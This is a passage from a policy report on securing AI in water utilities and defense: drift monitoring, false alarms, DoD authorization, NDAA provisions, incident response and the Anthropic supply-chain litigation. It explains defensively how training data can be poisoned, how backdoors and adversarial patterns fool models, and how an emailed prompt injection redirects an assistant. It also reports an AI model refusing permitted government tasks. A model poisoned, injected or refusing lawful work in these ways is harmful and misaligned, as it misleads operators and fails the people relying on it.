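One common method is the population stability index. The plant divides the range of readings into bins and compares the share of training readings in each bin, $p_k$, with the recent share, $q_k$:

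$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the plant compares last month's chlorine readings with the training data:

| Chlorine (mg/L) | Training share | Recent share | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40% | 50% | 0.022 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
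| Above 1.0 | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.20. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is a minor shift and one above 0.25 is a large one, so 0.20 is worth investigating. These thresholds are only conventions, so the plant should set its own by checking how much the index varied in past years when nothing was wrong.

The choice of comparison data also affects drift detection. Chlorine breaks down faster in warm water, so comparing July with a full year of training data may cause a false drift alarm every summer. Comparing July with previous Julys would avoid this.

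A high index means that the inputs have changed, but the detector may still be accurate. The detector can also become less accurate while the index stays near zero. For example, a new brand of sensor might produce the same range of readings but fail in a way that was not in the model's training data. The plant therefore needs technicians to recheck a sample of the detector's outputs.

### Telling drift from poisoning

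The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which is what an attacker who has tampered with that data wants. The agencies tell operators to watch for both drift and manipulation but give no test for telling them apart. Bochman argues that utilities are very far from being able to say with confidence whether an AI failure came from a technical error, bad data or an attack.

How quickly sensor readings change is an unreliable clue to the cause. Sensors usually age slowly, but a new water source can change every reading overnight. An attacker could make a sudden change or alter the signals a little each week so that the change looks like aging.

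Looking for a physical cause is more useful. If chlorine readings fall, a technician can take a water sample and measure it by hand. If the sample matches the sensor readings, the water has changed, and maintenance records may show why. If it doesn't, either the sensors are failing or someone is altering their signals. A spare sensor wired separately from the network can help show which.

Now suppose the detector gets worse just after retraining. The plant can test the new version and the previous one on the old, carefully checked readings it kept out of retraining, and on some recent readings that technicians have verified:

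- If the new version does worse than the previous one on the old readings, the problem probably entered during retraining. The cause could be poisoning, honest labeling mistakes or too few examples of older conditions.
- If both versions do well on the old readings but badly on the recent ones, conditions have probably changed and the retraining didn't cover the change well enough.

In the first case, the vendor can retrain several times, leaving out a different data source each time. If accuracy recovers only when the vendor leaves out one contractor's labels, investigators know whose records to examine. They still have to find out whether the contractor was careless, dishonest or hacked.

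These tests can still miss a backdoor. They also take time, so the plant shouldn't retrain automatically whenever the index rises. It would be safer to go back to simple rules for a few days while someone finds out why it rose. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously updating models with new OT data, but a plant that does this without holding the data for inspection gives an attacker regular opportunities to insert a backdoor.

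### 288 false alarms a day

The plant's detector could be accurate and still overwhelm the staff. Suppose it checks 200 sensors every minute and wrongly flags a sound reading 0.1% of the time. The expected number of false alarms each day is

$$200 \times 1{,}440 \times 0.001 = 288$$

The detector would raise an alarm every five minutes, or 288 a day. If each takes two minutes to dismiss, staff would spend 9.6 hours a day on them. Under ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for industrial alarms, one operator can manage at most roughly 300 alarms a day from all equipment, so the detector alone would almost reach that limit.

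Few of the alarms would be real. If two sensors fail each week and the detector catches 95% of failures, staff would get an average of 1.9 real alarms a week among about 2,000 false ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so operators would probably learn to dismiss them. For this reason, the agencies tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

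The plant could require three flags in a row before sounding an alarm. If errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to one in nearly ten years. But the same air bubble or electrical noise may affect several readings in a row. If each false flag has a 50% chance of continuing into the next minute, the 288 flags form about 144 episodes, and a quarter of those last at least three minutes, so the plant would still get 36 false alarms a day.

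It would help more to make fewer decisions. The detector could look at an hour of readings from each sensor and give one answer, which cuts the number of daily decisions from 288,000 to 4,800. The plant could then add a check that doesn't use the model, such as comparing the sensor with its neighbors. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms:

| Design | False alarms per day | Real faults caught | Share of alarms that are real |
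|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per minute | 288 | 95% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One decision per hour | 4.8 | 95% | About 1 in 19 |
| Hourly, with a separate check | 0.5 | 86% | About 1 in 3 |

The table assumes that the hourly detector has the same error rates as the original, which the vendor would have to demonstrate. The last design also misses nearly three times as many faults as the others, and all hourly designs respond more slowly.

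An hour between checks may be too long for the sensors that control dosing. If there are five, the plant can keep checking those every minute, which produces 7.2 false alarms a day, or 0.7 with the separate check. Hourly checks on the other 195 sensors bring the lower figure to about 1.2 a day. Faults that don't affect treatment can go on a maintenance list instead of interrupting the operator. Conventional alarms should still sound immediately when chlorine leaves its safe range, regardless of the model's output.

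The plant should write a limit on total false alarms into the contract, for example no more than two a day across all 200 sensors, because a vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy on valid readings and still deliver the first design in the table.

### AI use and failures so far

Surveys suggest that many industrial organizations are trying AI but few rely on it heavily. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey on one use of AI, defending OT from attack. It found that 87.7% of respondents were using, testing, evaluating or planning AI tools for this purpose, but only 7.9% had deployed them for several functions and only 5.0% had an agent in production.

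Fewer respondents had safeguards for AI than were interested in using it. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and only 7.6% had tested those controls and were very confident in them as a result. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Nozomi Networks, which co-sponsored the survey, sells OT security products and so has an interest in showing that safeguards are lacking.

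In a Cisco survey of industrial networking teams, 61% said they were actively deploying AI in industrial settings and 20% reported mature use at scale, according to longform.social. The 61% figure is higher than the other survey's partly because Cisco's question covered AI for any purpose. Neither survey counts informal use. Robb reports that staff in power plants and utilities widely use ChatGPT and similar tools, and would use them on their phones if employers banned them, but gives no figures.

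There is much less evidence of actual failures. Bochman's best-known kind of scenario is hypothetical. In it, AI saves $2 million on electricity but slowly wears out pipe joints until a main breaks and causes $100 million in damage. The scarcity of evidence doesn't show that AI in plants is safe, because few plants use it for important decisions and investigators may not recognize when a model contributed to a failure.

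The well-documented attacks exploited much simpler weaknesses. In the summer of 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been on the internet. CISA urged utilities to take exposed controllers offline (Water Online, *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*). A plant with an exposed controller should fix that before spending money on testing a model for backdoors.

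### Whether small utilities can follow the advice

Critics doubt that the utilities most in need of this guidance can use it. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write that about 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that many of these lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. They also write that about 80% of all water systems lack even basic protections. Utilities that still use default passwords are unlikely to set up an AI governance board or a test network.

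Small utilities may also feel the most pressure to adopt AI. Bochman describes their position as "maximum pressure, minimum capacity", because experienced workers are retiring and vendors promise that AI tools can replace some of those workers' knowledge. Dankaart told Robb that the lack of AI skills in OT teams would be a major challenge. CSET's workshop report recommended tailoring and prioritizing guidance for organizations with fewer resources. The 2025 principles are 25 pages long and don't include a short version for very small plants.

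A small utility can decline to use AI, which avoids the work of monitoring a model for drift. The agencies encourage this when an older tool is good enough. A utility that does adopt AI can keep the work manageable by starting with a small pilot, as Dankaart advises. But declining becomes harder as vendors build AI into ordinary control products, and a utility may not know that it has a model to govern.

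Another reply is that vendors can do most of the security work, which is the aim of secure by design. Small told ClearanceJobs that guidance like this becomes concrete when buyers demand transparency and failsafes, and when insurers and boards ask whether operators follow it. Such pressure could help small utilities if large ones win better standard terms from the same vendors. A state or an association of utilities could also negotiate the five contract points once for all its utilities.

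Direct help is the most convincing answer, but there is little of it so far. The administration has started a pilot program in Texas in which security companies find and fix weaknesses in water systems at no cost to the utilities. A Senate bill would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Divided equally among roughly 50,000 water systems, that is $12,000 each, which is well below a technician's salary but could pay for shared specialists. Kramer and colleagues call the current efforts well intentioned but say they don't address the underlying causes.

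Larger, better-funded organizations also struggle to track their equipment. Greig reports that, two years after the deadline, only 7 of 22 federal civilian agencies in a government audit had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and other connected devices. Under the 2025 principles, plants should keep a similar inventory of their AI components. That may be the best place for a small utility to start, because with the vendors' help, someone can list in an afternoon every product that contains a model, what it can affect and how to turn it off.

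## Approving and buying AI for defense and intelligence use

The Defense Department can't start using any system until a senior official has signed an authorization to operate, whereas a water utility can connect a fault detector to its network as soon as its manager agrees. Staff seeking authorization for an AI system use the department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The current version came out on July 14, 2025, nine days before the AI Action Plan.

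The guide covers every AI system that the department runs or that a contractor runs on its behalf. Most of it is advice, and each program chooses the parts that suit its system. Programs must still get a signed authorization, because older department policy requires it.

Suppose an Army program buys a small reconnaissance drone. An onboard image classifier labels vehicles as tanks, trucks or civilian cars, and a soldier sees the labels on a tablet next to the live video. A company trained the classifier on aerial photographs and plans to deliver a new version every month.

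### The model and the computer that runs it

The Pentagon divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. For the drone, the infrastructure includes the onboard computer, the radio link and the tablet. The infrastructure needs its own authorization to operate, but the model does not. The team assesses the model separately, in a process called Assess Only, and adds the evidence to the infrastructure's file. One official then decides whether to authorize the whole package.

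This arrangement saves work because the model can rely on logins, encryption and logs that the infrastructure already provides. The program can also replace the model without starting over.

The guide makes the authorizing official responsible for security risk but not for the model's performance, although performance figures should inform the decision. Some failures involve both, and the official and the program's test team could each assume that the other has dealt with them. For example, an enemy might paint a pattern on a tank that causes the classifier to label it a truck.

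### Categorizing the drone

The team starts by rating how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, became wrong or became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high. For the drone, the team might choose these:

| Objective | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate | The images show where the unit is looking, and a stolen model would let an enemy practice fooling it |
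| Integrity | High | A wrong label could hide a tank or lead to an attack on civilians |
| Availability | Moderate | The soldier can still watch the video without labels |

The ratings determine the starting set of safeguards. Civilian agencies usually apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system. The military keeps them separate, so the drone can have strong protection against tampering without the most expensive backup equipment.

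The Department of Defense recommends reviewing the ratings at least every time the system comes up for reauthorization, and considering the model's outputs as well as its inputs. For example, a month of labeled photographs could reveal a unit's plans even if a single photograph of a road is harmless. If commanders later begin using the labels to choose targets, the program also has to revisit its ratings and follow the department's policy on autonomous weapons where it applies.

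### Choosing and adapting the controls

The team then selects controls from the military's version of NIST's catalog. The Pentagon's guide has tables that list threats at each stage of an AI system's life and mark which controls suit the infrastructure, the model or both. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI kept by the nonprofit MITRE. The team might apply some of the listed controls like this:

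| Control | What the drone program does |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Records who supplied and labeled each training photograph |
| Integrity checks | Compares the model's hash with the approved one before each flight |
| Dual authorization | Requires two people to approve a new version |
| Protection of stored information | Encrypts the weights in case an enemy recovers a crashed drone |
| Fail in known state | Shows plain video if the classifier stops working |

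For some systems, the department also wants the intelligence agencies to judge whether the AI gives US troops a technical advantage. If it does, the equipment is subject to stricter rules on preventing an enemy from taking it apart and copying it.

Tailoring means changing the controls that don't fit the system. The drone's computer may be too small to keep full logs in flight, so the team could store a summary and upload it after landing. The team must record the change in the security plan. Any remaining risk goes into a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

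The tables are weakest on adversarial examples. The guide lists 23 threats and attacker techniques for deployed systems, including evasion, and recommends the same general measures for all of them: configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency plans, scanning and monitoring. None of these would stop an enemy from covering a tank with a patterned sheet that makes the approved model mislabel it, because the drone would still photograph a real scene and encrypt the image correctly.

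Elsewhere in the guide, the Pentagon calls for testing AI in realistic, contested conditions. For this drone, this testing probably matters more than most of the listed controls. DARPA's SABER program is building red teams that could run such a test, but a small drone program may not have access to them.

### Assessing the evidence

The assessment team first scans the infrastructure for known vulnerabilities, fixes the serious ones and then retests the model, because a software change can affect how the model runs. The team also gathers the model's source, training background, integrity checks, code reviews, test results and software bill of materials. The guide ties the bill of materials to the same OMB policy as the attestation requirement. OMB ended that requirement in January 2026, so a program that wants a bill of materials should now put it in the contract.

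Vulnerability scanners check for flaws that someone has already found and cataloged. These catalogs don't include failures such as a classifier missing tanks in snow, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the drone's model works, even though it is good evidence that the drone's computer is secure.

The guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough, and tells teams to agree with the authorizing official on what they must show at each stage of approval. For the drone, they might agree on 92% accuracy in field trials and a drop of no more than ten percentage points when a red team that knows the model attacks it with printed patterns. Without figures like these, two officials could both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions about the same drone.

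### The decision, and what happens after it

The official can approve the drone, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as requiring soldiers to confirm every label against the video before reporting it. If the team can't fix a serious flaw in time, the official may still approve the drone, but has to justify the decision and record the remaining risk.

The company updates its model every month. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, although the team must assess the new model and the official has the final say. This spares the program 12 full reviews a year, but it also gives an attacker inside the company a monthly chance to slip in a bad version under a lighter review. The program can reduce that risk by testing each version on its own images, which the company has never seen, and by keeping the previous version ready.

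The team also must decide before launch when it will retrain the model. After launch, it must monitor the system and review the controls at least once a year. The guide leaves the accuracy thresholds and the frequency of performance checks to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the system's owners. An official can approve a system without monitoring, but only with a written exception.

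If the Navy wants the same drone, it can reuse the Army's evidence, a practice called reciprocity. It still has to check that the evidence fits its own use, since tests over desert roads show little about how the drone will perform over boats in fog. When the drone goes out of service, the program has to destroy the weights, training data and test results, all of which would help an enemy learn how to fool the drone's successor.

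### The 2025 risk construct

In September 2025 the Pentagon, which had begun calling itself the Department of War, announced a new approach to cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Officials said the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work, which left systems vulnerable and delayed their delivery. They wanted continuous, automated checks to replace reviews of a system at a single point in time.

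The construct has five phases. For the drone, engineers would plan the protections in the design phase and add them in the build phase. Testers would attack the drone in the test phase. Automated monitoring would start in the onboard phase, when the drone enters service, and dashboards would alert staff to problems in the operations phase. Ten principles apply throughout, including automation, reuse of earlier assessments, and a focus on the most important controls.

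The largest change is continuous authorization, under which a program keeps its approval as long as its monitoring shows that the system remains secure. A flaw that appears at a random time between annual reviews goes unnoticed for six months on average. With daily checks, the average falls to 12 hours, provided the checks can recognize the flaw.

Daily checks can detect an altered model file, a missing patch or an unusual login, but not a dormant backdoor. They may even miss an ordinary loss of accuracy, because nobody at the front line records the correct label for each vehicle.

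None of the ten principles deals specifically with AI. The tailoring guide, published two months earlier, follows the old framework's steps and says that the CDAO and the department's chief information officer still have to define what an AI system must do to earn a continuous authorization. A drone program therefore has a detailed guide to the old process, but neither document gives criteria for AI under the new one.

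### What Congress ordered in sections 1512 and 1513

Congress has since turned some of this guidance into law through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the secretary of defense to put in place a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, adopt frameworks that industry already recognizes, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The secretary must also train staff to find AI-specific weaknesses.

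Section 1512 names seven threats:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a model file
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction, or copying a model by querying it
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

The seven threats on the list apply more to language models than to the drone. The list omits adversarial examples, probably the most obvious threat to a battlefield classifier. Congress introduced the list with "including", so the Pentagon can add adversarial examples, and the required standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". But a policy that addressed only the seven named threats might not cover attacks like the painted tank.

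Congress also ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report due to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission, including foreign models, and specify what further powers or money the department needs.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. Congress didn't require it to publish the policy or the report, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that they are late. The department does plan to train cybersecurity staff in AI, as *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November, but that training may not teach them to find a backdoor in a model.

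U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which is aimed at contractors, requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft and incident reporting, and it must protect model weights, training data, source code and evaluation software. The most capable systems take priority, and their contractors may have to protect them at a level similar to that of a national security system.

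The secretary must amend the Pentagon's contract rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement) or take similar action so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department must follow the framework. As far as feasible, the secretary must also build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department uses to check that contractors protect its information.

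Extending certification could close an important gap for the drone company, because current certification covers the computers that hold the Army's information. An extended version could also require the company to check its training photographs for tampering and restrict who can change the model's weights. It is much easier for an assessor to verify that the company has these procedures than to verify that the classifier resists a painted pattern, so certification would probably improve the company's procedures more than the model.

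Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for a status update within the same 180 days and a timetable in the framework itself. It also told the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. That instruction could justify sparing a small supplier an expensive requirement, but also a long delay.

### Other provisions and the 2027 bill

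The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several related sections. Section 1533 requires the secretary to form a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. If the team sets actual thresholds, drone programs would no longer have to negotiate them with each official. Section 1532 bars the department from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments.

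The rules for fiscal 2027 were unsettled in the fall of 2026. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to add safeguards to the 2027 defense act. Proposals for that act on AI incident reporting or rapid deployment will be binding only if the final text includes them, so contractors should plan around the 2026 law for now.

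### The two requests in the Action Plan

In the Action Plan, the White House asked the Pentagon to refine its frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible and generative AI. Responsible AI is the department's term for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The department's 2023 responsible AI toolkit covers much of what the cybersecurity guide leaves out, including how well a model has to perform.

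The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Defense Department's efforts to use AI responsibly in *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. In February, the responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions. The council that coordinates responsible AI efforts across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

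Officials told GAO that other priorities had kept them from organizing the council's meetings. One was guidance on generative AI, which a blog post on the audit, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), describes as a toolkit. Much of the office's work on generative AI came before the White House made its request in July 2025, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon revised the toolkits in response.

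In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed what the department means by responsible AI, saying it should involve models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO. He also made a model's objectivity a main criterion for buying it, but neither change makes a model harder to attack.

The White House also asked the director of national intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' general policy on AI. It is not publicly clear whether the standard exists. The agencies could have issued it internally, since many of their rules are not public. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also called for policies on AI testing standards in section 6603 of the 2026 act. These policies are to address performance, safety, transparency and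 other qualities for common intelligence uses. A standard that met the White House's request could presumably satisfy much of that requirement.

### Speed against checks

Hegseth's January strategy prioritized speed, calling for an "AI first" fighting force, emphasizing a wartime footing and setting new timelines for AI development. In August, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for AI-assisted software development and took effect on September 8 (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Congress also sought speed, ordering mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems.

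Faster approval can improve security. Suppose a drone company fixes a weakness that lets an enemy hide tanks from its drones under a common type of netting. If approval takes 90 days instead of five, soldiers fly the weaker version for another 85 days. Much of the old process also consisted of producing the same documents again for each new official, and cutting that repetition doesn't reduce safety.

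But some of the necessary work can't go much faster. A red team needs weeks to design, print and fly over patterns meant to fool the classifier, whereas a computer can check a hash in seconds. Managers with a fixed delivery date will be tempted to shorten the red team's work, because the result is uncertain and a failure would cause further delay. Section 1507 gives red teams some protection by barring the secretary from eliminating certain cyber testing teams without a formal certification to Congress.

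The staff shortage is harder to excuse. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and the responsible AI office had three people, enough to spend about two working days a year on each use. The individual services do most of the reviewing, but the central office could offer them little help. The CDAO also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering office.

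Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The drone example supports that view, because a weapon is ineffective as well as insecure if an enemy can fool its classifier with a painted sheet. The Pentagon could speed up its paperwork and still require the field test. Its strategy would be easier to defend if it had filled the other seven positions first.

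### Anthropic and the vendor's influence over its model

Hegseth also ordered in January that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. It did so under two different laws (Anthropic, 2026), so two courts reviewed the decision. Much of the litigation concerned free speech and fair procedure, but it also raised a question for AI buyers about whether a vendor's continuing influence over its model is a security risk.

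The government's first argument was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave this warning in a four-page memo and added that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) describes evidence that once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or a contractor, the company cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence and shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned model as a future update.

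Anthropic's possible influence therefore takes several forms, and a buyer would handle each differently:

| Form of influence | Evidence in the case | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the running model | Anthropic has none on the department's systems | Run the model on servers the vendor can't reach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Claude has declined some government tasks | Test the tasks that matter before relying on the model |
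| The next version | The department and its cloud providers test each version before use | Keep the approved version and replace it only after testing |
| Limits in the contract | Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them | Negotiate, or buy from someone else |

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the chance that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to cover hidden acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, but that the government had shown no reason to think Anthropic would. The department's own actions also weakened its case. It had cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and a day after the designation Michael told Anthropic's chief executive that the two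 sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The law before it covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", which is broader than "an adversary". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

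The courts described some of the same events differently. Lin found that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and that the company worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department before the designation that he did not object to the military operation. Katsas's main concern was that the department couldn't be sure of the model.

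Katsas's concern about reliability is reasonable. A model that refuses an order at the wrong moment has failed the soldier, even if nobody meant any harm. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), saying that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

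But that description fits every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. If unpredictability and built-in refusals are enough, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI company. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, objects to the ruling's breadth and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

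The government's lawyer told the appeals court that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Trust matters because tests for backdoors are weak. A clean result from the backdoor scanner in the earlier example makes a backdoor only about nine times less likely, so a buyer who first put the chance at 1 in 100 should still put it at about 1 in 900. A buyer with good reason to distrust a vendor should therefore not rely on testing alone.

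The government has difficulty showing a "good reason". Its evidence consisted mainly of hard bargaining, public criticism and one executive's question about an operation. This shows that Anthropic might refuse a contract term, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would secretly sabotage a product, which would be a crime and probably ruin it. The refusals trained into Claude are a better-documented problem, but the department can find many of them by testing and choose another model if they get in the way.

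Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government answered that it had to act quickly, and added in California that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately cover Claude inside a subcontractor's product. This is a real problem because a program may not know which models its suppliers use. A bill of materials and a contract clause would address it with less damage to the vendor, but Lin found no sign that the department had considered such alternatives.

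The appeals court's decision still stood in November. Anthropic had asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

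The drone program faces the same risk on a smaller scale, because its supplier sends a new classifier every month. The program can insist on holding its own copy of each approved version, with the right to keep using it if a later version fails the Army's tests or the company withdraws. It can do this without deciding how far to trust the company.

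## Sharing threat information and responding to incidents

An organization that keeps its own copy of an approved model can revert to it when something goes wrong. Whether this helps depends on what went wrong and when, which staff usually don't know at first.

Suppose that on September 14 a technician at the water plant tests the supply by hand and finds less chlorine than a sensor reports. The sensor has been drifting for nine days, and the fault detector never flagged it. The maintenance records show two similar misses since late July, although the detector used to catch this kind of fault.

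### Recognizing an incident

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop, proposes sorting AI incidents into two categories. The first covers attacks on the AI system, such as poisoning its data or stealing the model. The second covers harm the AI causes through misuse or malfunction when nobody has compromised its security. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, similarly separates intentional incidents such as backdoors from unintentional ones such as data drift and user error.

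The plant's three misses could belong to either category, and finding out which may take weeks, so the plant should start its response based on what staff can see. It already planned to turn the detector off after more than two misses in the last 20 confirmed faults, and the same threshold can trigger the incident plan.

### Saving the evidence and falling back

Staff should save the evidence first, because the usual repairs destroy it. Restarting the server clears its memory, and retraining may overwrite the weights. Many systems also delete old logs automatically. The plant needs copies of the running weights, the program that cleans the readings, the settings, the training archive with its provenance record, and several months of inputs and outputs. Staff should hash each copy and store it where nobody who runs the detector can change it.

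Investigators can compare the hash of the running weights with the one in the model registry, which takes seconds. If the two differ, somebody altered or replaced the file after the plant approved it. If they match, either the approved version has the fault or conditions at the plant have changed.

Investigating an incident that involves a language model requires more evidence because the model's answers can vary. For the email assistant, staff need the exact text the model received, including its standing instructions and any documents it retrieved, and a record of every tool it used. If a vendor hosts the model, the plant has to ask the vendor to keep that version and its logs before an update replaces them. The purchase contract should give the plant the right to have them kept.

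The plant isolates the detector by taking its output off the operator's screen and stopping all retraining, so that suspect data can't enter another version. The pumps and conventional alarms keep running. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that ordinary incident response is inadequate for systems when nobody can observe why they produce their outputs. An organization that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than it needs to.

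Meanwhile, operators go back to simple rules and manual checks. Testing the five dosing sensors by hand on each of three shifts, at ten minutes a test, takes two and a half hours a day. A plant can probably sustain that for a few weeks.

Isolating an agent also means revoking its accounts and reviewing what it has already done. Disconnecting the model does not restore an inspection that the email assistant has canceled.

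### Why restoring a backup may restore the fault

The vendor retrains the detector on the first of every month, and the plant keeps the last six versions. On September 14, the plant has the versions from April through September. An ordinary recovery plan would restore the August version.

Suppose investigators later learn that in February an attacker took over a contractor's account and began labeling slow chlorine failures as "sound". Every version since March 1 was trained on those labels. The effect grew as false labels accumulated, so nobody noticed it until late summer. The plant keeps only the six latest versions, and all of them are poisoned. It deleted the last clean version, from February, the day the vendor delivered the August one.

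A backup of an ordinary server can also contain an intruder's software, but staff can often find and delete the malicious file. They can't fix the detector this way because its fault is spread across its weights. The plant needed to keep at least eight monthly versions to have a clean one in September. A small detector takes up little storage, so the plant could have kept every version.

Even with a complete set, the plant has to decide what to restore:

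| What the plant restores | What happens |
|---|---|
| The August weights | The detector still misses slow failures |
| The February weights, with the current training archive | The detector works until the next retraining puts the fault back |
| The February weights and the February archive | The false labels are gone, but so are seven months of honest ones, and the detector doesn't know the newer sensors |
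| The February weights for now, followed by retraining without the contractor's labels since February | The known poison is gone and most of the recent data remains, but this takes longest |

The last option is usually best, provided the provenance record shows which labels came from the contractor.

Before investigators find the hacked account, the plant can estimate when the problem began by testing every saved version of the model on the same verified examples. Suppose the examples are 40 slow failures from past years. If the February version catches 36 of them, the May version 27 and the August version 18, the problem probably began in the spring. Someone other than the contractor must have labeled the examples, or the test may contain the same false answers as the training data.

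This test can't show when a backdoor was introduced, because every version might catch 36 of 40. Investigators then have to go back to a version from before the suspect source first supplied data, which may mean discarding good versions along with bad ones.

Restoring the model does not fix a prompt injection, because the attacker never changed the model. If the injection came in an email, that email is still in the inbox, and the restored assistant may read it and follow its instructions again. Staff have to remove the email, delete any notes the assistant saved from it, and revoke the permission that allowed the damage.

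Organizations can base these procedures on published examples. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes sample playbooks for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection. A small plant could adapt one and add the names and phone numbers of its staff and vendor.

### What other organizations learn from a report

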